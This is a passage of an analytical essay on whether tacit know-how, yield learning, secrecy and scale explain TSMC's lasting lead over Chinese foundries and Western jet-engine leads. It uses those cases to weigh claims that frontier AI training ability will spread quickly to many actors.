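# Why leads in chipmaking and jet engines lasted, and whether frontier AI training is like them

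## Tacit know-how and the puzzle of the two long leads

A foundry manufactures computer chips that other companies design. A turbofan is a jet engine whose core turns a large fan, which pushes extra air around the core. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, and developers train it by running an enormous computation over text and other data.

In chipmaking and jet engines, a few firms have held long leads over Chinese rivals. Taiwan's TSMC has stayed ahead of SMIC, now China's largest foundry, since SMIC was founded in 2000. Chinese engine makers have tried to catch up with General Electric, Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce since the 1970s. The science was never secret, and any good engineering library has books on the physics of the transistor and the thermodynamics of the gas turbine. China also had the money and the resolve. In written testimony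 to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described the country as still "aggressively pursuing semiconductor self-sufficiency". The leads lasted anyway, which casts doubt on the common argument that no lead in frontier AI models can last because rivals read the same papers and can buy the same machines.

### The argument that frontier AI will spread

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, put most of that argument into a few lines of an essay of May 2026, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* The core techniques of AI are well known, they write, and AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Adversaries, states above all, can match frontier capabilities within months, so dangerous capabilities will inevitably become widely available. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI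 Race* (2026) goes the same way, with the reminder that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years. Laid out in steps, the reasoning runs:

1. The methods are public, or soon will be.
2. Money buys whatever the papers leave out, meaning equipment and experienced people.
3. A determined actor with money therefore catches up soon.
4. Training frontier AI is a technology of this sort, so frontier AI will spread to many actors.

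Chips and engines meet the first condition as far as the science goes, and China had the money, yet the third step failed. Either China could not buy what the papers left out, or catching up took something that the list omits. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a candidate when discussing biological weapons. They point out that an attacker with a capable AI model would still have to obtain materials and equipment and apply tacit know-how. They do not ask whether a training run has a similar requirement. It may require very little tacit know-how because so much of the work is software, but this would have to be shown.

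The claim that "frontier AI will spread" is also ambiguous. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes a fixed level of capability from the moving frontier. Reaching a fixed level gets cheaper fast, and a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Training the best current model, meanwhile, keeps getting more expensive. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, builds an economic framework on the first trend, in which more actors find a given capability worth acquiring as its cost falls, and export controls delay its spread for a limited time. Both make a good case that today's capabilities will reach many actors, but neither shows that many actors will be at the frontier together. Chip foundries have long been able to match the world's best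 chips of ten years earlier while remaining far behind the leaders.

A little algebra shows what the disagreement is about. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of AI competition between two countries, gives the follower two sources of progress: its own research, and a fixed share of the gap that closes each month as the leader's knowledge leaks across. Write L for the leader's level, B for the follower's, r for the follower's own research and δ (delta) for the share that leaks:

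dB/dt = r + δ(L − B)

The model becomes simpler than the paper's if the leader advances at a constant speed g and r is also constant and below g. The gap then settles at (g − r)/δ, where leakage makes up the difference in speed. Dividing by g gives the lag in months, (1 − r/g)/δ. If a follower's own research runs at half the leader's speed and a tenth of the gap closes each month, the follower trails by five months. If only half of one per cent closes each month, it trails by a hundred months, more than eight years. The spread argument amounts to a claim that δ is large for AI, and tacit know-how is one reason why δ can be small.

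This argument is about the spread of the ability to make a technology, not the use of it. A country can be much better at one than the other. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) notes that the Soviet Union pioneered new technology across many sectors in the 1950s and 1960s but was poor at getting its own industry to adopt it. Conversely, a country might put AI into every office without being able to train a frontier model.

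### What tacit know-how is

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, who started *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognize a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how they do it. As the philosopher Tim Thornton observes in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (2013), the slogan leaves open in what sense we cannot tell the rest. It may mean that nobody can tell everything at once, or that there are some things nobody could ever tell.

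The difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to copy a technology. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds, though most real skills mix all three. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if they made the effort, but don't because the expert takes it for granted and the novice doesn't know to ask. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Polanyi wrote down a formula relating the rider's tilt to speed and the radius of the turn, but no human rides by it, although a fast enough robot might. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and includes the rules of a living language and the sense of what other road users will do, which a cyclist needs in traffic.

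Collins ranks the kinds of tacit knowledge by how strongly they resist being put into words, with the relational kind weakest and the collective kind strongest. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, disputes the collective kind, objecting that Collins's evidence shows only people interacting, not a group holding knowledge separately from its members. A rival that hires a whole working team might get all of the know-how if Turner is right, but the team may still lack the surroundings it worked in if Collins is right. On either view, hiring one star engineer brings over only part of what the old employer could do.

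*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) lists four ways in which a difficult procedure that depends on tacit know-how becomes routine. People learn things that were not obvious through contact with each other. Better science explains what practitioners were doing without noticing. People take a skill to new places before anyone has put it into words. Sometimes a manufacturer builds the skill into a machine that anyone can switch on. A follower can pursue better science alone, but the other three ways require access to people who already have the skill or to machines that embody it.

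### Learning to build a laser

Collins first came across the problem in the early 1970s, among physicists building a transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser. Gas lasers of the time would not run above about half of atmospheric pressure, because the electric discharge meant to energise the gas evenly collapsed into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this by sending very short pulses across the laser instead of along it. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, so money was no obstacle, and someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

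In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to (*The TEA Set*, 1974). He interviewed their members, and later those of five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried and much had been published by then. They learned by visiting or telephoning a laboratory with a working laser, or by exchanging staff. Of the twelve transfers Collins traced, four involved a person moving for a long stay. Two attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device both failed.

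In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained one reason a laser could fail. The circuit diagram shows a line joining the capacitor to the top electrode but doesn't specify the length of the wire. A builder working from it naturally left the heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a long wire up to the electrode. The wire had too much inductance (opposition to a sudden change in current), and the laser would not fire. Visitors to a laboratory with a working laser had seen the capacitor mounted on a metal frame close to the electrode, and they built the same frame.

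Some of them copied the short wire without knowing that it mattered. Thornton doubts that this should be called knowledge, since nobody knew the thing in question. The objection has force as philosophy, but it makes little difference to the follower, because experts cannot pass on a reason they do not have.

Builders could also go wrong by taking too much care. One source laboratory handed over the equations for the curved shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. A laboratory that took this seriously found the job impossible. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that perhaps six months and £2,000 were lost because the laboratories didn't compare notes.

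The evidence comes from a dozen laboratories and one device, a laser, and Collins himself thought the case probably untypically suited to his thesis, since the field was new and the work was done by hand. Reinvention was also possible, as a British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more complex version. Some of the knowledge that looked tacit had simply been withheld. In the 2021 interview Collins remembered the information in the journals as very good, but in 1974 he had judged the early articles too thin to build from, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told him that what one publishes is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The 1974 account is safer to rely on because it was written close to the events. Collins's *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* later classed much of the laser builders' know-how as relational, the kind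 that a patient explanation can make explicit.

The laser study is good evidence that papers can be insufficient and that contact with people who have the know-how can be necessary. But the barrier dissolved fairly quickly, so the study is poor evidence that tacit know-how alone can hold off a rival for decades. The sapphire case is better evidence of that. A team at Moscow State University reported that its sapphire crystals rang for an extraordinarily long time when struck. Western laboratories didn't match the measurement until the summer of 1999, about twenty years later, after a Russian physicist had worked with a group in Glasgow. Collins attributes part of the delay to missing tacit know-how, but the Cold War had also kept the two sides apart, and Western physicists wondered whether the Russians simply had better crystals.

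### Five barriers that look the same from outside

A factory makes bad parts if its engineers lack the tacit know-how for a process, but also if it could not buy the right machine. An observer who sees only the bad parts cannot tell which problem caused them. At least five other barriers produce symptoms like those of missing know-how.

| Barrier | What the follower lacks | What would remove it |
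|---|---|---|
| Tacit know-how | Practice that nobody has fully written down | Experience, or people who have it |
| Secrecy | Recipes, drawings or data that the leader has on file | A leak or a theft |
| Tools that no one will sell | A machine it cannot yet build | An export licence, or a home-built equivalent |
| Supplier networks | Outside firms able to deliver parts and materials to specification | Access to those firms, or years spent raising new ones |
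| Certification | Approval from a regulator or a customer | Tests and a record of safe service |
| Scale | Enough orders to spread its fixed costs | Customers, or a state willing to cover losses |

Tacit know-how is hardest to distinguish from secrecy. Collins's relational class includes secrets that people keep on purpose, although his earlier sapphire paper treated "concealed knowledge" as a separate category. The distinction matters for how technology spreads, because a thief can obtain secrets but little tacit know-how. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". In AI, secrecy alone may not protect a lead for long. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) supposes that if the leading groups neither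 published nor leaked their methods, outsiders would have to rely on what the open-source community knows, "perhaps several months behind the frontier", though this estimate is a guess.

One way to tell the barriers apart is to imagine removing them in turn. If the follower got all the leader's files overnight, whatever part of the lag disappeared would have been due to secrecy. If the leader's experienced teams then joined the follower too, without their machines, any further reduction would have been due to tacit know-how. Even then, an airline could not carry passengers on the follower's engine until an aviation authority had approved it, and a foundry with a tenth of the leader's orders would lose money on every advanced chip.

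In practice the barriers reinforce one another. A purchased machine carries some of its maker's know-how, so a ban on the machine withholds that know-how too. Large orders lower a factory's costs and also give it more practice. How much each barrier contributed matters for the comparison with AI, because no AI developer needs an airworthiness certificate. If certification explained most of the lead in engines, that lead would be weak evidence of how long one in AI could last.

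### How to measure a lag

A lag is the time from the leader's first regular production of something to the follower's first regular production of an equivalent. Most confusion about lags in public argument comes from using some other date for the start or the end.

A demonstration means that something worked at least once. Regular production means that the maker can turn it out week after week at a predictable yield (the share of items that pass inspection). Production is competitive when a buyer with a free choice would pay a price that covers the cost. Years can separate the three. Even the TEA laser, a bench-top device, first ran in early 1968 but went on sale some time after the summer of 1971. The Canadians had classified it, so it did not become public until early 1970. A laboratory that first got one working in the summer of 1971 was over three years behind the first demonstration,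 about eighteen months behind the announcement, and slightly ahead of the first commercial sales.

Suppose a leader demonstrates a new engine in year 0, produces it regularly from year 2 and competitively from year 3, and a follower reaches the same stages in years 5, 8 and 12. The follower's lag is five, six or nine years, depending on the stage. Comparing the follower's demonstration with the leader's regular production mixes two stages and understates the lag as three years. Gilli and Gilli describe a cruder version of this mistake. When China displayed a mock-up of a stealth drone, the CH-7, at the Zhuhai air show in November 2018, some commentators concluded that China had passed the United States or soon would. A mock-up falls short of even the first stage, demonstration, and its shape reveals almost nothing about the drone's sensors or software.

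The word "equal" is also ambiguous. Chipmakers name each generation of process, or node, in nanometres, but the number no longer measures any one feature, so two factories can both advertise "7 nm" and sell different things. A lead can be measured backward, as the time since the leader could first do what the follower does now, or forward, as the time the follower will need to do what the leader does now. The two measurements agree only if the follower moves as fast as the leader did.

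For AI models, the closest equivalent to a demonstration is a high test score, and the closest equivalent to regular production is a model that customers can use every day. Competitive production would mean serving that model to millions of customers at a price that covers the cost of computing. The Asia Society is comparing what models can do when it puts the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14. A developer can close that gap and still lack the chips to serve its model on the leader's scale.

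## How a chip factory learns to make a new process work

In chipmaking, most of the difficulty in going from a demonstration to regular production is yield, the share of chips that work. A laboratory can show that the physics of a new transistor design works by getting one transistor to switch, but a factory must get billions to switch on every chip, on thousands of wafers a week, and physics textbooks don't explain how to do that.

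### From bare wafer to working chip

A wafer is a polished disc of silicon, 300 mm across in modern factories, that will carry dozens or hundreds of identical chips. It goes through the same cycle repeatedly. A machine deposits a thin film of insulator or metal. Another spreads a light-sensitive coating over the film, and a lithography machine projects one layer of the circuit pattern onto the coating. A developer washes away the parts of the coating that the light has softened, and an etching machine cuts into the film where the coating is gone. Instruments then check the width of the lines and their alignment with the layer below. An advanced chip has dozens of layers, and its wafer goes through roughly a thousand operations in about three months, counting every bake and rinse.

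Small failure rates compound over that many steps. If each of 1,000 steps leaves a chip intact 99.9 per cent of the time, only 37 per cent of chips survive them all (0.999 to the power of 1,000). At 99.99 per cent, 90 per cent survive. Real steps are not equally risky, and a factory can strip a badly printed coating and print it again, but this compounding is why chipmakers are so keen to remove steps. In TSMC's 5 nm process, one exposure with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light replaced about four steps that used the older deep ultraviolet light. Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, suggested this as one reason for the good yield.

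The steps also interfere with one another. Suppose a deposition machine leaves a film slightly thicker near the rim of the wafer, though still within the permitted range. Several steps later, an etching machine timed for the average thickness doesn't cut all the way through the film at the rim, so a metal contact there never reaches the transistor beneath it. Weeks later, the electrical test reveals a ring of dead chips. Etching for longer would fix the rim but might damage the centre, and changing the deposition might disrupt another step that depends on the same film.

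Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, studied how factories around the world cope with this. Even a module (a group of related steps, such as etching) that a factory had run for years often gave unexpected results when run alongside new ones. One manager told them that "every new module will have at least one major problem to solve". They judged that developing many of the steps relied on "art and know-how rather than science". The smallest features in production were then about 350 nm wide. Process science has improved a great deal since, but both features and tolerances have shrunk.

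### The arithmetic of yield

Chipmakers track two kinds of yield. Line yield is the share of wafers that reach the end of the process, and die yield is the share of chips on those wafers that pass the final tests. A chip may fail because a stray particle landed on it or because a step in the process drifted outside its tolerance. Appleyard and her co-authors found that drift was the more serious problem in new processes.

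Die yield depends on the chip's area, A, and the defect density, D, which is the average number of fatal flaws per square centimetre. If the flaws land independently and at random, a chip receives A·D of them on average, and the Poisson distribution gives the chance that it receives none:

Y = exp(−A·D)

Real flaws tend to cluster, as when a scratch crosses part of a wafer. For a given average density, clustering helps, because five flaws on one chip spoil only that chip. The usual correction lets the density vary from place to place according to a gamma distribution, and averaging over that variation gives:

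Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α)

A small α (alpha) means heavy clustering, and as α grows the result approaches the Poisson formula. The table applies both formulas to two chips, with α set at 2 for illustration. The smaller chip is about the size of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which measures roughly 140 mm² (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*). The larger is an AI chip of 800 mm², close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

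| Chip area | Defects per cm² | Average flaws per chip | Yield, random flaws | Yield, clustered flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 mm² | 0.1 | 0.14 | 87% | 87% |
| 140 mm² | 0.5 | 0.7 | 50% | 55% |
| 800 mm² | 0.1 | 0.8 | 45% | 51% |
| 800 mm² | 0.5 | 4 | 2% | 11% |

A wafer costs about the same to process however many of its chips work, so the cost of each good chip rises as yield falls. Cutting the defect density from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the cost of a good phone chip by a little over 40 per cent. For the AI chip, the cost falls by a factor of about 25 if flaws are random, and nearly 5 if they cluster. Designers limit the cost of defects by building spare circuits into large chips and switching off the faulty ones. Even so, a foundry that is somewhat behind on defects can make money on phone chips and still lose heavily on large AI chips.

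### Why volume matters

Engineers have to find a flaw before they can remove it, and rare flaws only show up in large numbers of chips. Suppose a fault kills one chip in ten thousand. On a pilot line that runs 20 wafers a week, with 400 chips on each, the fault will appear less than once a week, and engineers will probably put the dead chip down to chance. A factory that runs 20,000 wafers a week will get about 800 dead chips, enough for engineers to see whether the chips were all at one edge of the wafer or all passed through the same machine. One such fault hardly matters, but several hundred of them together would ruin several per cent of output.

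Once engineers suspect a cause, they change a setting, run more wafers and see whether the pattern goes away. As yield rises, the cost per good chip falls, which attracts more customers, and their orders expose more faults. Making a variety of chips also helps, because different designs stress different parts of the process. When TSMC presented its defect figures in April 2025, it named production volume and product diversity as the main drivers of improvement, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*.

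However, Hatch and Mowery's *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998) found that yield improved through deliberate effort, not as a by-product of making more chips. Their earlier paper with Appleyard reported that a factory could learn faster by assigning more engineers to experiments and problem-solving. But a troublesome new process drew engineers away from older processes in the same building, so those processes improved more slowly.

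A leading chipmaker pays to gain experience, and its customers sometimes share the cost. One TSMC contract guaranteed the buyer a yield of only 65 per cent on the first 300 wafers. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) cites that contract and estimates how far foundries hold down prices to gain experience that will lower their later costs. If foundries had ignored that benefit, Taiwanese prices would typically have been about 9 per cent higher, the largest difference for any country in the study. The estimate comes from an economic model, not TSMC's accounts, but it is consistent with the company treating early orders partly as a way to learn.

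### TSMC's record down to 2 nm

TSMC usually compares each new process with its predecessors at the same age. In August 2020 its 5 nm process, N5, had 0.10 to 0.11 defects per square centimetre, fewer than the 7 nm process had at the same age. The 7 nm process had reached 0.09 within three quarters after volume production began. The lower density in the table above is therefore close to what TSMC achieves once a process has matured.

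The 2 nm process, N2, was a harder test because it introduced a new kind of transistor. Since the mid-2010s TSMC had used FinFETs, in which the gate (the electrode that switches the current) wraps around three sides of an upright fin of silicon. N2 uses gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds a stack of thin silicon sheets. Two quarters before mass production, N2 nonetheless had fewer defects than the 7 nm and 3 nm processes at the same stage. The comparison with 5 nm is less clear. Tom's Hardware reported that N2 had fewer defects than 5 nm, but then described a chart in which N2 started out with more. TechPowerUp cited a Taiwanese newspaper's report that the two were comparable. All of these figures come from TSMC's presentations to customers, so the company chose which results to show.

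N2 entered mass production in the last quarter of 2025, as TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reported, and five factories were due to start ramping up production during 2026. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, N2 rose from 3 to 8 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue, while gross margin fell from 67.7 to 66.4 per cent. An analyst quoted in *台積財報速評》Q3優於財測！2奈米占比衝8% 毛利率下滑有原因* (蘇, 2026) attributed the fall mainly to the new process.

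TSMC's experience with N2 already seems to be helping with the next generation, A14, which it expects to mass-produce in the second half of 2028. By mid-2026 the yield on a test memory chip made with A14 was close to 90 per cent. N2's yield on the same kind of chip was just over 50 per cent in April 2023, when it was roughly as far from mass production. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* attributes the difference partly to what TSMC learned about gate-all-around transistors from N2. That is plausible but unproven. The test chip is also much easier to make than a processor, because a memory array repeats one small pattern.

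### Copy Exactly!

Intel has an unusual policy, called Copy Exactly!, for moving a working process from one factory to another. The receiving factory reproduces the original down to details that have no known effect on the chips. At a workshop whose proceedings were published as the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), the economist David Mowery said that Intel copied the placement of the equipment and even the length of the pipes because it did not fully understand its own process. He called this a remarkable case of "pre-scientific problem solving".

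Intel's engineers did not know which pipe lengths mattered, so they kept them all the same, just as the laser builders copied a short wire without knowing why. If nobody at Intel could specify this knowledge, a rival could not get it by stealing documents or by hiring the engineers and questioning them. The rival would need a working factory to copy and the owner's permission to measure everything in it.

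But Copy Exactly! also shows that a company can move know-how without putting it into words if it controls both the factory that has the know-how and the one that needs it. Rivals are therefore held back by lack of access as much as by the difficulty of writing the know-how down. TSMC guards access too. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that in October 2026 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, discussed a possible collaboration on Terafab, a chip plant planned by Elon Musk, and insisted that TSMC would have to operate any such factory. A company would make that demand if its skill lay in its operating teams, but also if it only wanted to keep its recipes secret.

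Hatch and Mowery found that some of what engineers learned in a development facility applied only there and was effectively lost when the process moved to manufacturing. New processes did better when the two sites were close together and used the same equipment. Serôdio claims in *Is AI the new breadwinner?* that a new factory with identical equipment and written procedures can still trail the original by tens of percentage points of yield, because its staff lack the old team's intuition for diagnosing problems. He gives no source for the figure, so it should carry little weight.

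IBM's engineers, by contrast, wrote in 1982 that a gain in yield at any one plant quickly reached the others. They regularly compared the plants in Burlington, Vermont, and Sindelfingen, Germany, and credited the spread of these gains to a system that measured each component of yield separately. The system turned part of the know-how into numbers that the plants could compare. Better measurement can also make know-how easier to share in other industries. Mowery noted that the chemical industry had already moved from trial and error in pilot plants to computer simulation of its reactions.

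### What economists have measured

Economists describe learning in a factory by its learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. To find out whether firms also learn from their rivals, they add a share of everyone else's output to the firm's own:

experience = own output + s × rivals' output

If s is 0, a firm learns only from chips it makes itself, and if s is 1, it learns as much from a rival's chip as from one of its own.

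Irwin and Klenow estimated both quantities for 32 makers of DRAM, the standard computer memory chip, from 1974 to 1992 in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994). They had no cost figures, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares. The learning rate averaged 20 per cent and s was about 0.3, so a firm learned roughly three times as much from a chip of its own as from a rival's. Firms learned as much from rivals abroad as from rivals at home, and Japanese firms, despite their reputation at the time, learned no faster than the others.

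An s of 0.3 greatly reduces a follower's cost disadvantage. If a leader has made eight million chips and a follower on the same 20 per cent curve has made one million, the follower's unit cost would be 95 per cent higher than the leader's if neither learned from the other. With s at 0.3, it would be only about a third higher. In a real industry, a firm's rivals together make far more chips than it does, and Irwin and Klenow calculated that the rivals' output usually contributed more to a firm's experience than its own.

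Purely tacit know-how, held only by each firm's own teams, should not spread between firms like this. But the data don't show how it spread. Engineers may have changed jobs or traded favours, which are the usual ways tacit know-how spreads. Irwin and Klenow checked whether partners in joint ventures learned more from each other than unrelated firms did, but their data were inconclusive. The companies, in the United States, Japan, South Korea and Europe, could also for the most part buy the same machines and meet the same suppliers.

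Newer estimates by Goldberg and colleagues bear more directly on TSMC because they cover foundries rather than memory makers. The researchers used about 17,000 survey responses from companies that bought chips from foundries between 2004 and 2019. They estimated a learning rate of 4 per cent when they assumed that each country's foundries learned only from their own output of a given technology, and 22 per cent when they also allowed for learning from other technologies and from foundries abroad. A foundry learned about seven times as much from its own output as from the same amount of foreign output. But there was again so much foreign output that, in total, foundries probably learned more from it.

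The main evidence for the foreign effect is that countries that adopted a technology late, including China, charged less from the start than the early adopters, Taiwan and Japan, had charged at first. Goldberg and her co-authors read this as a sign that latecomers had learned from the pioneers, but they concede that early subsidies could produce the same pattern. Some of the learning may also have come through better machines, or through customers and suppliers who worked with several foundries. They stress that none of this knowledge flows automatically, since firms can withhold it. For a country under export controls, the effective s could be much smaller than the study's average.

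The evidence is less settled on whether a lead carries over from one generation to the next. Irwin and Klenow found a substantial carry-over in only two of the seven memory generations they tested, and seven new firms successfully entered the market at the 64K generation without earlier experience. This is evidence against the idea that long practice makes a leader impossible to catch. Experience seems to last longer in logic chips. Goldberg and her co-authors found that foundries did learn across technologies. *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing* (Cabral and Leiblein, 2001) found that companies with experience of one generation were more likely to adopt the next, though experience with older generations made no visible difference. A follower may therefore be able to skip older generations, but perhaps not the one just before the generation it wants.

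Appleyard and her co-authors found that factories that began a new process with many defects struggled to catch up with those that began with few, especially in processes with the finest features. In their simulation of a 4-megabit memory chip that cost about $15 to make before any losses, one early producer with poor yields paid almost $14 more per good chip than the best producer in the sample. The gaps narrowed with time but had not closed after three years. Even so, entering the market late cost producers more than entering with poor yields, because prices fell so fast.

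### Intel and Samsung

Comparing Intel and Samsung with TSMC is the best available test of how much of TSMC's lead comes from something other than money and equipment. Both companies could buy the same equipment as TSMC, spent tens of billions of dollars, and already made advanced chips in huge numbers.

Intel led until the mid-2010s. It had planned to introduce its 10 nm process around 2016, but in 2018 it shipped only small quantities of a laptop processor with the graphics disabled, and it did not reach volume production until 2019. TSMC started mass production of its 7 nm process, which packs transistors about as densely, in 2018. Intel's managers blamed their own ambition. They had tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area in a single generation, and without EUV they had to build the finest patterns from several rounds of printing and etching. This is consistent with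 what Appleyard and her co-authors found, that a process takes longer to develop the more new steps it contains.

The episode is evidence against the simple view that know-how accumulates and the leader stays ahead. Intel still fell behind despite decades of experience and enormous volume, and Copy Exactly! was no use until there was a working process to copy. Even a disastrous generation, however, left Intel only about three years behind its own plan and roughly a year behind TSMC, rather than decades.

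By 2026 Intel was competitive again, at least on timing. Its 18A process, which also uses gate-all-around transistors, went into production in late 2025, at about the same time as N2, and the STEEL Team found it in the Panther Lake processors Intel was shipping by June 2026. Outside estimates generally put its transistor density below N2's. In October 2025 Intel's finance chief said yields were good enough to supply customers but not yet to earn the margins the company wanted, so 18A had reached regular production before it was fully competitive. Intel's volumes are also much smaller. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) puts N2 capacity at around 90,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, compared with perhaps 40,000 at most for Intel's main 18A factory, though the blog describes the TSMC figure as uncertain.

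Samsung's trouble came later, after production had begun. It announced initial production of 3 nm chips in June 2022, about six months before TSMC, and was the first company to use gate-all-around transistors. But Korean press reports repeatedly described its yields as poor, and most large customers took their 3 nm orders to TSMC. Samsung has not published the defect densities needed for a proper comparison. Some customers may also have hesitated because Samsung competes with them in phones and chips. Three extra years of practice with the new transistor did not give Samsung a lead at 2 nm, which suggests that early experience helps little without the orders to build on it.

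Samsung may soon get those orders. It has its own 2 nm process in production, and TSMC cannot make enough 2 nm wafers to meet demand. Amazon and Google were considering Samsung as a manufacturer in December 2026, according to *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026). Samsung needs customers of that size to improve its yields, but it can't win them until its yields are better.

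## How far Chinese chipmakers have come, and by what means

SMIC has tried almost every way a chipmaker can acquire know-how. Since 2000 it has hired a rival's engineers, copied a rival's documents, bought a licence, worked with customers, spent state money and recruited one of the industry's best process developers. Most of these helped, but SMIC is still well behind TSMC.

### Copied recipes and hired engineers

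SMIC's first factory started up quickly, installing equipment in August 2001 and qualifying production by December (Nenni 2009, *TSMC versus SMIC*). A trade magazine gave it an award for running four processes and making 18 products so soon, which TSMC later cited as evidence of theft. TSMC sued in December 2003, alleging that SMIC had hired more than 100 of its employees to get at its process data. Witnesses said SMIC had copied about 90 per cent of its 180 nm logic process. Emails disclosed in the case showed an SMIC executive asking a TSMC employee for process recipes and training manuals.

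SMIC settled with TSMC in February 2005 for $175 million, payable over six years. TSMC promised not to sue over the acts it had listed but did not license its trade secrets, according to Design & Reuse's *SMIC Reaches Settlement with TSMC*. In August 2006 TSMC sued again, alleging that SMIC had kept copying, even reproducing typing errors, for its 130 nm and 90 nm processes. A California jury found for TSMC on 61 of 65 trade-secret claims, as LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC* records. Days later, in November 2009, SMIC agreed to pay $200 million on top of the $135 million already paid under the first settlement (TSMC 2009). It also gave TSMC about 8 per cent of its shares, RTTNews' *SMIC Settles Pending Lawsuits With TSMC* reported. The $200 million alone was roughly a fifth of SMIC's annual revenue. SMIC announced the departure of its founder, Richard Chang, on the day of the settlement.

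The case is close to the thought experiment in which a follower gets the leader's files and some of its experienced staff overnight. SMIC could also buy the same machines, and it was soon producing chips at 180 nm, which TSMC had introduced only about two years before. Theft may not explain all of that speed, since Chang had built chip factories for decades and would have recruited experienced people anyway. But SMIC had acquired a finished process, and TSMC was already moving on to 130 nm. If the claims in the second lawsuit were true, SMIC needed to copy again for each new generation.

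SMIC also used legal routes. It licensed a 45 nm process from IBM at the end of 2007, and a Chinese profile of Chang, *芯恩——中芯国际张汝京的新征程*, puts the company's technology at 45 nm by 2009. Yet SMIC earned almost nothing from that generation before 2012, about four years after TSMC reached it. For 28 nm, SMIC had help from Qualcomm, an American chip designer that wanted a second supplier in China. *SMIC Mum on 28nm Revenue Prospect in 2015* (Patterson, 2015) reports that SMIC was still increasing production in May 2015, and that an executive told investors it was "a bit too early to say" what 28 nm would earn that year. A licence or a partner can supply a process and some advice, but SMIC still had to find and remove the defects in its own factories.

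### What state money bought

In 2014 the Chinese government set up a national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund. It buys stakes in companies, whereas older programmes mostly gave grants. The first phase raised about 139 billion yuan, the second about 204 billion in 2019, and the third 344 billion in 2024, nearly $100 billion in all at the exchange rates of the time. Officials hoped the second phase would attract a trillion yuan from other investors, according to China Policy's *largest IC Big Fund recipient catches up on foreign competition*. In 2020 the fund and a similar Shanghai fund put $2.25 billion into the subsidiary that makes SMIC's 14 nm chips.

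These sums are smaller than they look because the Big Fund had to cover the whole industry, including memory chips, machines and materials, whereas TSMC alone invested more than $160 billion between 2021 and 2025. SMIC, China's leading foundry, had capital spending of $8.1 billion in 2025, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. That was about a fifth of TSMC's roughly $40 billion. China as a country had the money to compete with TSMC, but SMIC spent much less, so some of its lag may be due to scale rather than know-how. Some of the fund's money was also misused, and in 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained its president and several of its managers.

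The best-known failure was Hongxin Semiconductor (HSMC), a local project outside the Big Fund. It started in Wuhan in 2017 with plans to invest 128 billion yuan and make 14 nm and then 7 nm chips. Its founders had no experience of chipmaking, but they recruited Chiang Shang-yi, who had run research and development at TSMC, as chief executive. They also bought an advanced lithography machine from the Dutch company ASML, and within weeks of its arrival they pledged it to a bank as security for a loan. The local government took over the company in late 2020 and dismissed the staff a few months later, before the factory had made any chips.

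HSMC had a star hire and a chipmaking machine but no working factory. It ran out of money too early to show whether know-how belongs to teams. The case shows more clearly that local officials lacked another kind of know-how, the ability to tell a competent chip project from a hopeless one.

### Liang Mong-song and the 14 nm process

Liang Mong-song led the development of TSMC's 130 nm process and later moved to Samsung. Many people credit him with Samsung's jump from 28 nm straight to 14 nm. TSMC sued him, and a court barred him from working for Samsung until 2016. He became SMIC's co-chief executive in late 2017. Zafar reports in *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted* that Liang brought a team of 200 engineers with him.

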